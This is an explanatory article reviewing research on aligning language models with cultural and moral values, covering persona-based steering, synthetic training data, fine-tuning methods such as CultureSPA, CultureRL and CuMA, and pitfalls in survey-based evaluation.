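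The program should apply less of the correction when the personas disagree more, because their average is then a less reliable estimate of the country's true leaning. Suppose each persona's leaning is an unbiased estimate of that true leaning, with variance τ². If the model needs a correction of Δ and there are N personas, the best share of the proposed correction to apply is Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N). With four personas and Δ = 1, that share is 80% when τ² is 1 and 50% when τ² is 4.

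Nobody knows Δ in practice, so DISCA approximates this rule. It runs two random searches for a small refinement that brings the model closer to the personas' leanings, penalising refinements that move it further from any of them. If the two searches give different results, it shrinks the refinement.

Dao and colleagues tested the method on seven open-weight models, using 310 dilemmas in the local language for each of 20 countries. The table gives the average misalignment score. The last column shows the score when the program ignores culture and divides every leaning by 8, which makes the model less decisive.

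| Model | Unadjusted | With DISCA | Reduction | Less decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.668 | 21% | 0.720 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.403 | 0.350 | 13% | 0.363 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.454 | 0.346 | 24% | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.466 | 19% | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.362 | 20% | 0.359 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 0.638 | 0.571 | 10% | 0.520 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.495 | 0.478 | 3% | 0.425 |

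DISCA reduced misalignment by 10 to 24% on the six larger models. On Phi-4, it did better than a simple form of activation steering, which scored 0.430. Dao and colleagues emphasise that Phi-4 with DISCA was closer to people's judgements than the much larger Llama without it, but Phi-4 was already closer than Llama before DISCA was applied.

### Is the improvement cultural?

Much of DISCA's improvement probably comes from making the models less extreme. The scores compare average rates, so a model that almost always spares the same side can improve by becoming less certain. Dividing the leanings by 8 beat DISCA on four of the seven models. That comparison is somewhat unfair to DISCA, because the researchers needed the human results to find a number that worked well. But it shows a model can improve this much without any information about a country.

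Dao and colleagues now attribute most of the improvement to averaging the personas and blending in the running average. Those two steps alone did at least as well as the full method on six of the seven models. The May 2026 version of the paper presented disagreement among the personas as the main source of the improvement, but their later analysis doesn't support this. When they stopped shrinking the refinement in response to disagreement, misalignment rose by less than 0.003 on every model.

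With the published settings, the running average has more than 90% of the weight by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas. The model's choice in that dilemma therefore depends mostly on the dilemmas just before it, and only slightly on who is in front of the car.

Dao and colleagues also tested whether the personas' country mattered by giving two Qwen models the profile of a randomly chosen wrong country. Average misalignment rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 for the smaller model and from 0.395 to 0.412 for the larger one. The right profile was better in just 11 and 12 of the 20 countries, respectively. In another test on the same models, the corrected answers were no closer to the right country's judgements than to those of countries assigned at random. So DISCA seems to bring models closer to people in general, but there is only weak evidence that it brings them closer to a particular culture.

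The same four models improved by only 2 to 7% on open-ended scenarios, compared with 10 to 24% on the A-or-B dilemmas. In the open-ended version, the model writes one response without a persona and one as each persona, and a second model estimates which option each response favours and how confidently. DISCA then corrects that estimate but doesn't change the wording of the response.

The gains may be smaller because a second model's estimate of confidence is cruder than a probability read directly from the model itself. There was also less to correct, since Llama's misalignment started at 0.471 on the open-ended scenarios, compared with 0.849 on the others. Or the personas may affect which letter a model picks more than what it writes. This last possibility would matter most for whether steering reproduces what a culture notices morally, but these results can't distinguish it from the other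 two.

Neither version measures which features of a situation a model picks out, because each dilemma is built around a known difference between the groups. A model can learn from the benchmark's results how much weight to give age in a particular country, but at the dinner someone first has to notice that age is relevant.

### Choosing the answer that fits a set of values

In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the values explicit. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, chooses between ready-made responses to a question. A language model reads the definition of an attribute and a few scored examples, then scores all the responses together on that attribute. For moral questions, the attributes are the five moral foundations and liberty. The model scores the responses several times to make the results more reliable, and the program selects the response whose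 scores are closest to a target profile.

Suppose the target for the uncle's town is 0.5 for care, 0.3 for fairness and 0.9 for authority. One response, that the accountant should have told his uncle privately, scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Another, that he was right to speak up, scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. The program picks the first because its distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17, compared with about 0.94 for the second. It would pick the second if the target were high on fairness and low on authority.

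This method is easier to inspect than activation steering because a user can see the scores and adjust one target without changing the others. Adams and colleagues report that it outperformed several other methods on two benchmarks they adapted from existing datasets. The benchmark on morality uses questions from the forum AskReddit, chatbot responses to them, and crowdworkers' judgements of which moral foundations each response upholds or violates.

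The profile only sets how much of each attribute a response should show. It doesn't change what counts as respect for authority, which depends on the definition, the examples and the scoring model. People in the uncle's town might think that letting an elder announce a wrong total is more disrespectful than correcting him, but raising the authority target wouldn't give the model that information.

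The list of attributes is also fixed before anyone describes the dinner. If the scoring model counts both the uncle's embarrassment in front of guests and the order of age as matters of authority, a single target has to cover both, even though the woman noticed one and the man noticed the other. Combining them is inaccurate, but this may not affect any of the scores.

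## How are models fine-tuned on a culture, and where do the training data come from?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. It can bring a model's survey answers closer to a country's than prompting alone does, but the extra improvement is sometimes small. Training on one culture can also make the model worse at representing others. For most cultures, nobody has a large collection of text recording what members think is right and why, so researchers often use data synthesis, in which a language model writes the training examples.

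### From survey questions to training examples

CultureLLM, which Li, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from 50 questions in the World Values Survey and covers nine cultures. A typical item is the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud", with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". To make Turkish training data, the researchers pair each question with an answer that represents average Turkish opinion. A language model then rewords the question, perhaps as "I have tried above all to give my parents a reason to be proud of me", and the answer stays the same.

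Paraphrasing 50 questions into 500 examples stops the model from depending on one wording of each question, but it adds no information about Turkey, because the examples still contain only 50 Turkish opinions.

CulturePark, from some of the same researchers, has a language model play people from different cultures in conversation and uses what they say as training data. For example, a Turkish character might say that his parents' pride mattered more to him than his salary, and an American character might ask whether he ever resented that. Unlike survey answers, the conversations can include reasons, but the model has made those reasons up.

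CulFiT trains models on critiques in several languages. A training example might contain a question about how to behave at a Turkish wedding, a poor answer, and a comment in Turkish on what the answer got wrong or left out.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained a model without using any human answers. Their method, CultureSPA, has four steps:

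1. The model reads sample questions from the World Values Survey and writes new ones. It wrote 1,000 on each of 13 topics, such as religion and corruption, and the researchers removed 153 of the 13,000.
2. The model answers every question with no culture mentioned, and then again as a person from each of 18 countries.
3. A program compares the answers. If the model picks option 1 with no culture mentioned and option 3 as a Kenyan, the program keeps the question and the Kenyan answer. If the model picks option 2 both times, the program discards them.
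4. The researchers fine-tune the same model on what remains, with the country named in the prompt.

The program kept 62,127 examples, or about 27% of the possible question-country pairs. Answers changed most often on religion, security, corruption and the economy. They changed least when the model answered as an American, which fits the evidence that models' default answers are already close to American opinion.

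To test the result, Xu and colleagues compared the model's survey answers with each country's most common answers. A score of 100 means the model always picked the most common answer. If every question had four options, a model that was always one option off would score about 67.

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, averaged 62.3 when the prompt named no country and 66.2 when it named one. CultureSPA training raised the second score to 67.3, or to 68.0 when the training data came from prompts that also asked the model to consider how the culture relates to others. Most of the improvement therefore came from naming the country. The training helped Mistral 7B more, raising its score with the country named from 61.7 to 65.6.

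Xu and colleagues also tested the rule for choosing examples. Training on the same number of answers that did not change with the country improved the match for countries such as Canada and Britain, but worsened it for those in Asia and Africa. A random selection did better, and the answers that changed did best. The researchers infer that an answer that changes with the country is more likely to represent that country accurately.

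The changed answers were clearly more useful for training, but some may still be inaccurate. The rule also removes every question where a country's answer matches the model's default, so the model could learn that Kenyans always differ from that default. This might encourage exaggeration, and similar exaggeration could explain why naming Finland moved GPT-4o so far from Finnish opinion.

### Rewarding agreement with norms

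Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, used reinforcement learning instead of training on example answers. They selected 62 survey questions on which the most common answers differed between countries and which GPT-4o classed as closely related to cultural values. They reduced each question to a short concept. For example, a question about whether work should come first, even if it means less spare time, became "Work prioritization over leisure". A program sorted the concepts into eight groups, and the researchers combined each concept with a country's most common answer to state that country's norm.

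During training, the model writes several responses to a question. The program finds the group of norms closest to the question, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each response with the country's norms in that group. A response scores 1 if it supports at least one norm and contradicts none, -1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or irrelevant.

As in Fu and colleagues' method, training then reinforces responses that scored above their group's average. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.83, so their weights are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes responses like the first two more likely and responses like the last much less likely.

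Zhao and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 3B, using 500 of CultureLLM's questions, without the answers, for each of nine countries. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on CultureLLM's questions and answers. The table averages their results over the nine countries. The Hofstede column gives the distance from published national scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, so lower numbers are better. The last column gives the model's F1 score for detecting offensive language, hate speech, bias and similar content. F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

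| Training | Match with World Values Survey | Distance from Hofstede's scores | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary, one model per country | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, one model per country | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary, one model for all | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model for all | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure. The survey results are the least convincing evidence for it, because the norms came from the same survey. Hofstede's questionnaire is a more independent test. The effect on moderation varied a great deal. The shared model's score rose from 34.8 to 61.9 on the Chinese tests but fell from 45.6 to 43.6 on the Bengali ones.

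One drawback is that the reward treats the most common opinion as the country's norm. If 55% of a country puts work before leisure, a response that expresses the view of the other 45% loses a point. Responses did match the survey more closely, but the reward doesn't train the model to express the minority view 45% of the time.

### Whose idea of the culture?

The circularity objection to synthetic data is that they contain the generating model's picture of a culture, including its mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly portrays people in a certain town as judging everything by family honour. The characters it plays will talk about honour, and a model trained on their conversations will talk about it more often. If the researchers then use a similar model to judge the results, it may rate the mistake as accurate.

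The objection applies to some methods more than others. CultureLLM's questions are partly synthetic, but its answers reflect real survey responses. CultureRL takes its norms from real respondents and uses a model to judge which responses fit them. CulturePark's dialogue and CultureSPA's answers depend on what the generating model already associates with each culture.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. In one test without fine-tuning, their prompt included the country's real answers to five similar survey questions. The table shows the six countries where these answers made the most difference, and the average over all 18.

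| Country | Country named | After CultureSPA training | Five real answers, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Bolivia | 60.4 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| Thailand | 67.1 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| India | 63.1 | 63.9 | 69.3 |
| China | 65.5 | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| United States | 70.3 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| Australia | 69.5 | 71.4 | 64.3 |

On average, five real answers helped as much as training on 62,127 synthetic ones. They were especially useful for Bolivia and three Asian countries, where the synthetic data had made little difference. The model evidently lacked some information about Thai opinion and couldn't produce it by questioning itself. Real answers made the results worse for the United States and Australia, perhaps because the program picked examples with similar wording, which may not concern the same values. Combining CultureSPA with the real answers gave an average of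 68.5, so the model's own knowledge still helped.

The human-written seed questions seem to have mattered much less. Xu and colleagues got an average score of 67.29 with all 260 questions and 67.28 with one per topic.

Synthetic data is hard to check for cultural accuracy. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o review 260 of the generated questions, and 88.5% passed on all four criteria. But the criteria covered only whether the questions and options made sense and fitted the topic. A question could pass all four and still have an answer that hardly any Kenyan would give. Checking for this would have required asking Kenyans, or at least using Kenyan survey data.

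None of these studies compared a model trained on examples corrected by members of a culture with one trained on the uncorrected versions, so it isn't known how much human checking would improve the results. Some evidence suggests that the source of the values matters more than the language, which would make translating American examples into Japanese a poor substitute for asking Japanese people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a study by Yuu Jinnai in which a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms outperformed one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms.

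### Surveys, encyclopaedias and stories

Many researchers save computing time by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are two much smaller tables. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training sets only 131,072 numbers. A developer can keep one adapter for each culture and load whichever a user needs.

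Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined whether such adapters learn anything specific to their culture. They followed CultureLLM's general approach with newer models and trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, which they defined by language and region. The Arabic survey data came from Iraq and Jordan, for example, and the Spanish data from Argentina and Mexico. They used three kinds of training data:

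- survey items, such as the one about making one's parents proud;
- Wikipedia articles about a culture, such as one on the history and religions of the Arab world;
- NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories about them. In one story, Elena texts her friend Tom to ask whether it is a good time to visit, and on arrival asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time. The question is whether her behaviour is socially acceptable.

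They tested the adapters on 68,607 texts from 59 datasets. Most involve recognising offensive or hateful language, but a few involve spotting spam, where culture presumably matters less.

If the adapters had learned about their own cultures, each should have beaten the others on its own culture's tests. With survey data alone, this mostly didn't happen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Spanish adapter did best on the tests for eight of the ten cultures, and only the Chinese and Spanish adapters did best on their own cultures' tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues call this cultural interference.

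They summarise the pattern with a distinctiveness score. For each culture, they divide its own adapter's F1 score by the best score any adapter achieved on that culture's tests, then average these ratios across cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on the Korean tests and the best adapter on those tests, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea contributes 30/40 = 0.75. The table gives the average F1 score of the adapters on their own cultures' tests, with the distinctiveness score in brackets.

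| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 29.6 (0.76) | 39.2 (0.81) | 48.1 (0.92) |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 31.2 (0.78) | 37.3 (0.80) | 46.0 (0.90) |
| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 (0.89) | 40.0 (0.83) | 47.7 (0.94) |
| All three | 38.2 (0.76) | 37.9 (0.73) | 44.1 (0.86) |

Fine-tuning on survey data made all three models slightly worse at the tests. Adding NormAd helped Llama a great deal, but Gemma and Qwen still did no better than they had without fine-tuning. Adding Wikipedia as well made every model worse than it was with the survey data and NormAd.

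Survey training reduced the share of Llama's replies that were unusable, for instance because it repeated the text instead of classifying it, from 21.2% to 10.8%. The F1 score did not rise, so the usable answers may have become less accurate. Adding NormAd lowered the unusable share only to 8.9%. That change is too small to explain the 11-point rise in F1, so NormAd's stories and norms probably taught Llama something useful for the task.

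Whether they taught it to distinguish cultures is less certain. Ten identical adapters would get a perfect distinctiveness score of 1.0, because each would tie for best on its own culture's tests. A higher score can therefore mean that the adapters became more alike.

For Llama, an adapter trained on survey data alone averaged 0.76 of the best score on its own culture's tests and 0.72 on other cultures' tests. Adding NormAd raised these averages to 0.88 and 0.80. The matching adapter's advantage roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, but scores on other cultures' tests rose about two-thirds as much as scores on an adapter's own tests. Only the Spanish adapter was the best one for its own culture.

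The choice of sources may have added to the confusion. The "English" adapter was trained on American survey answers and the Wikipedia article on the culture of England, and the "Portuguese" one on Brazilian survey answers and an article on Portugal. The number of NormAd items also varied, from 27 for Korean to 239 for Arabic.

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested whether cultural training damaged general knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology. The paper's text describes an improvement for the instruction-tuned Llama after survey training, but the reported score fell from 45.4 to 42.8. Training on both the survey data and NormAd gave a score of 50.4. Training on NormAd alone gave 19.6, but 72.3% of the replies were unusable, so the drop probably wasn't mainly a loss of knowledge.

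### Correcting one group at another's expense

Czolgowski and Iyasele found a more direct form of interference when they tried to correct a model's worst errors. They asked three models to answer 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people, defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which was missing from the latest wave of the World Values Survey.

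The only test question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average human answer was 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. For each persona, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of real people who fit that description, and divided it by 9 so that the maximum was 1.

No model was closest to people from its own country. Alibaba's Qwen3 4B did worst on Chinese personas, at 0.436, because it gave moderately or highly religious answers for people who are mostly secular. Bielik 11B, a Polish model, averaged 0.173 for China, 0.249 for Slovakia and 0.288 for the United States.

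The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter for each of these two models, using the five personas that the model represented worst. These were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. Each training example gave a persona, a survey question on a subject such as politics or the economy, and the most common answer among real people who fit that persona. None of the questions were about religion. Bielik's adapter used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes to train.

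The table shows how the distance from human answers changed on average. A minus sign means that the model improved.

| Personas tested | Bielik, trained on five American personas | Qwen, trained on five Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| The five in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five personas it was trained on. But its answers became more religious for nearly every persona, which improved its results for Slovaks and worsened them for Chinese people. Its five worst personas, all American before training, were all Chinese afterwards, and four of those five were over 65. The distance for the least educated elderly Chinese men rose by 251%, to 0.439.

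Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training redistributed the error instead of removing it. In their figures, though, the error also grew slightly. Bielik's average distance from human answers across all 63 personas increased by about 0.013, because the losses among the other 58 outweighed the gains among the five.

They suggest that Qwen's training failed because the model was smaller or because its earlier preference tuning had made it harder to train toward secular answers. Qwen also started further from its targets, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three factors.

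Every training answer was an option number, so both adapters may simply have learned to favour certain numbers, without learning much about Americans or Chinese people. Training another adapter on the same questions with shuffled answers would have tested this. More test questions would also have tested it, because the survey's questions use different scales, and a shift towards higher numbers looks like greater religiosity only because 10 happens to mean "very important".

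The study still gives good reason to test cultures that the training did not target. Across the 58 other personas as a whole, the changes were not statistically significant for either model, but that result alone would not have revealed a 50% increase in error for Chinese people.

### One model for all cultures, or several?

Bielik's training data contained nothing to keep its Chinese answers where they were. Training one model on many cultures together might avoid that problem, and it is cheaper to maintain. In three comparisons, it did at least as well on average as training separate models or adapters:

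- CultureSPA scored 67.3 with one model for all 18 countries and 66.8 with one for each.
- Zhao and colleagues' shared models matched the survey better than their separate ones, and did about equally well on the moderation tests.
- Adilazuarda and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama averaged 34.6 on the offensiveness tests with one survey-trained adapter for all cultures, compared with 28.0 with separate ones.

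A shared model also sees many times more training data than a single-culture model, so these results don't prove that training on one culture's data improves results for another. Average scores can hide losses on individual cultures. In Adilazuarda and colleagues' test of the untuned Llama, the shared adapter scored 15.1 on the Greek tests, and the Greek adapter scored 36.1.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUMA* that an ordinary dense model, which uses all its weights for every user, is badly suited to conflicting values. If half the training examples teach it that a young man should correct his uncle's arithmetic and half teach it that he shouldn't, the two halves push the same weights in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues say the model then settles on a bland average that suits neither group of users, which they call mean collapse.

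They give a proof for a simplified case. If values form two distant clusters and the model can represent only a single bell curve, the best-fitting curve is centred on the overall average. For example, if half a population answers 2 on a ten-point scale and half answers 9, the curve will be centred on 5.5, even though nobody gave an answer near it.

The proof depends heavily on that simplification. A language model can give "2" and "9" a probability of 50% each, and it can give different answers to different people if the prompt describes them. So the argument identifies a pressure towards averaging, but doesn't show that a dense model must average.

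Sun and colleagues' method, CuMA, adds eight adapters to one model. A small router chooses between them based on the text and a description of the person, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". It computes the adapters' scores as s = W_r[h ⊕ e_d], where h is the model's hidden state, e_d is a list of numbers representing the description, ⊕ joins the two lists, and W_r is a table of weights learned in training. The model uses the two adapters with the highest scores. If those scores are 2 and 1, the adapters get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the model adds their weighted outputs to its own.

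The router learns which people can share an adapter, without anyone assigning one to a particular country or religious group. When Sun and colleagues plotted its choices for 65 countries, the groups resembled those on the Inglehart–Welzel map. For instance, Islamic countries tended to use similar adapters, as did Confucian countries.

On a benchmark built from the World Values Survey, models had to predict people's answers from descriptions of their demographics. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B. "Distance" is the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer probabilities and the distribution of people's answers.

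| Method | Weights trained, as a share of the model | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in prompt, no training | 0% | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 40.1% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| HydraLoRA, which routes by text alone | 2.31% | 45.4% | 0.279 |
| CuMA | 4.15% | 50.6% | 0.188 |

CuMA beat full fine-tuning by about five percentage points. Its accuracy also held up well, at 48.1%, for kinds of people left out of its training, while HydraLoRA's fell to 36.2%.

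Part of this advantage comes from using the description of the person. When Sun and colleagues removed that description from the router, accuracy fell to 47.1%, but the distance from the distribution of human answers rose only slightly, from 0.188 to 0.197. It rose to 0.266 only when they also removed the part of training that keeps the router from overusing a few adapters. Spreading the work over several adapters seems to have improved the match with the human distribution more than sorting people by culture did.

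Sun and colleagues report that the dense models' predictions were less certain than CuMA's, which they take as evidence of mean collapse. But uncertainty isn't necessarily a fault, because people who fit the same description often disagree. CuMA's predictions were also closer to human answers, which is better evidence that it is more accurate.

CuMA was also tested on written responses, using two datasets of human preferences: Community Alignment, which covers controversial topics, and PRISM, which links people's profiles to their conversations with models. With GPT-4o as the judge, CuMA's best version beat the untrained model in 78.2% of cases on Community Alignment and 76.8% on PRISM. A single LoRA adapter beat it in 65.5% and 62.2%. Five human annotators agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of 100, which supports the ratings, though asking people from the cultures concerned would be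 more informative.

CuMA needs to know who the user is. Sun and colleagues point out that this information may be missing, wrong or private.

### What the data could teach about noticing

A survey item states the issue. The item about making one's parents proud can teach a model that many people in a country share that goal, but it doesn't train the model to notice a parent's pride in an account of a family dinner where nobody mentions it. The same is true of CultureLLM's paraphrases, CultureSPA's new questions and the answers used to train Bielik, however accurate they are.

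A story can leave the reader to find the issue, but it needs to include irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. Elena's story contains almost nothing except her efforts not to impose on Tom, so it is the kind of tidy vignette that Kilov and colleagues criticise.

Adilazuarda and colleagues made this easier still by starting each NormAd example with the culture's background, followed by a rule of thumb, the story, and an explanation. The model had therefore read the rule before it reached the events. If the story came first and the explanation immediately after it, the model would have to work out which facts would appear in the explanation. Researchers could make that change without collecting new data.

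General descriptions of a culture could still help. NormAd's background on Egypt includes the norm that younger people defer to older ones. A model that has learned this norm might recognise that the accountant's correction breaks it. But the model couldn't infer from the norm how many guests would think of it.

Critiques like CulFiT's come closer to capturing what a culture notices because they can identify what an answer left out. A person from the uncle's town might read a model's account of the dinner and object that it never mentioned the guests. But if a language model writes the critique, the critique can include only the omissions that the model detects. Self-training on moral reasoning, as in the MET-D method, carries a similar risk.

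CultureRL could currently give a response that condemns the accountant a point for supporting respect for elders, whether or not the response says anything about the people at the table. To reward noticing, it would have to compare the features a response mentions with those that local people mention.

Training on the most common answer, as Czolgowski and Iyasele did, would also be a mistake here. If 70 townspeople in 100 mention the uncle's embarrassment and 20 mention the inaccurate sum, a model trained that way would learn to always mention the embarrassment and never mention the sum. It would be better to train the model on all 100 accounts in the townspeople's own words, since it could then learn roughly how often each feature comes up.

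## Does better agreement with surveys carry over to other behaviour?

If a steering method brings a model's survey answers closer to people's, that is some evidence that the model will also choose differently in a concrete situation. But the change in its choices seems to be small, and for some values it doesn't appear at all. The survey result can also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

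### The same question in another format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from cross-national opinion surveys, each with four ordered options. They either reversed the order of the options or had the model write out its answer instead of giving the option's number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of reordering the options for a shift from one country's views towards another's.

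People's answers also depend on the format of a question, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much those answers shift when the same options are reversed. But survey organisations ask each question in much the same form everywhere, so these effects should largely cancel out when they compare two countries. The effects don't cancel out when a researcher compares people with a model that was given a different format.

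Leaving out a neutral option can matter even more. Mantas Mazeika and co-authors had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose it every time. Dang and colleagues' scenarios and the trolley problems used to test DISCA also force a choice between two options, so they may make a model's preferences look stronger than they are.

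Khan and colleagues then prompted the models to answer for each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers differed from people's answers 6.14 times as much as the answers of people in different countries differed from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a culture than a steered model.

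The ratio may overstate the problem if, as seems likely, the comparison used each country's average answer. Suppose two countries average 0.50 and 0.55, a gap of 0.05. A model that has to pick one of four options can only answer 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Its best choice, 0.67, is 0.17 from the first country and 0.12 from the second. Even with the best available answer, the model would look, on average, nearly three times as far from people as the two countries are from each other.

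Some results are more stable. Asseri and Asseri collected 288,000 answers from JEV using eight versions of the request, and the difference between its Saudi and American personas kept the same direction in all eight. But JEV doesn't write text, which may make it steadier than a chatbot. Getting the direction of a difference right is also much easier than getting its size right.

### Decoding and scoring

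Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, examined how the model produces its answer and how the researcher scores it, two choices that many studies barely discuss. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models in English, German and Czech. The models either gave only a number or explained their reasoning first.

He also compared greedy decoding with sampling. In greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable next word, so it gives the same answer every time. In sampling, it picks at random among likely words, so its answers vary between runs.

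One of his measures was the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning first, its difference from American answers was 0.188 with greedy decoding and 0.022 with sampling. The United States and Britain were 0.009 apart, and the most distant pair of countries, Germany and Iran, were 0.069 apart. Depending on the decoding method, then, the model was either about as close to Americans as some other Western countries are or much further from them than Iranians are.

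The measures can also give conflicting results. When Llama 3 8B answered with only a number, switching from greedy decoding to sampling reduced its mean squared difference from American answers from 0.098 to 0.073. But its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole spread of answers is from the Americans', rose from 1.71 to 2.99.

Libovický recommends having the model reason before it answers, taking at least 100 samples, and reporting several measures. The mean squared difference stabilised after about 100 samples, but the divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used one to ten samples.

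### When the averages match but the people don't

Suppose 100 people in the uncle's town say whether they agree with two statements: young people should defer to their elders, and nobody should correct a relative in front of guests. A researcher then puts both statements to a model 100 times.

| | Townspeople | Model's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with both | 35 | 50 |
| Agree only about elders | 15 | 0 |
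| Agree only about guests | 15 | 0 |
| Agree with neither | 35 | 50 |

Half of the townspeople agree that people should defer to elders, and half agree that it is wrong to correct a relative in front of guests. Half of the model's runs agree with each statement too, so the model gets a perfect score on any measure that takes the questions one at a time. But the two answers correlate at 0.4 among the townspeople and at 1 in the model. Of the 50 townspeople who believe in deferring to elders, 15 see nothing wrong with correcting a relative in front of guests, while none of the model's runs combine those two views.

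Libovický's self-correlation distance is designed to detect this. For every pair of questions, he calculates how strongly the answers correlate across human respondents and across runs of the model, then combines the differences between the two correlations into one number.

| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of countries | 0.009–0.069 | 0.64–0.95 |
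| Mistral 7B and Americans, reasoning first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B and Americans, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Americans, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 |

Mistral came closest to the American averages, but the way its answers related to one another resembled the American pattern much less than the Iranian pattern did. Its answers were too consistent with one another. This may be partly because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. The models were also small and were given no personas, so a varied set of personas might do better.

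Fine-tuning can improve a model's agreement with a survey while making its answers more uniform. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Agreement with people's answers rose for all six. The researchers also measured how much answers differed between personas from different countries, on a scale where real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. They matched each country better on average because they gave the most popular answers for almost every persona.

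A model can also score well on some countries by luck. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models placed every country near the middle of nearly all of Hofstede's scales. A country that is actually near the middle will then seem well represented, even if the model can't distinguish it from other countries.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Even a sound survey result shows only what a model states. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether models' choices match their stated values. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings, and took 56 values from Schwartz's classification. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

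In the first task, the researchers asked a model to imagine being from the country and rate how far it agreed with each value, or how much it resembled someone who held it. In the second, they asked it to choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt, then converted them to "agree" or "disagree" and compared the two tasks.

| Model | Mismatched items | F1, United States | F1, Philippines |
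|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 16.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, mainly because of the F1 scores. The gap looks larger in these scores than in the mismatches, because F1 leaves out every item on which a model endorsed the value in both tasks. Suppose that out of 100 items, a model endorses the value in both tasks on 75, rejects it in both on 10 and gives different answers on 15. Its F1 score is 20/(20 + 15) ≈ 0.57, although its answers match on 85% of the items.

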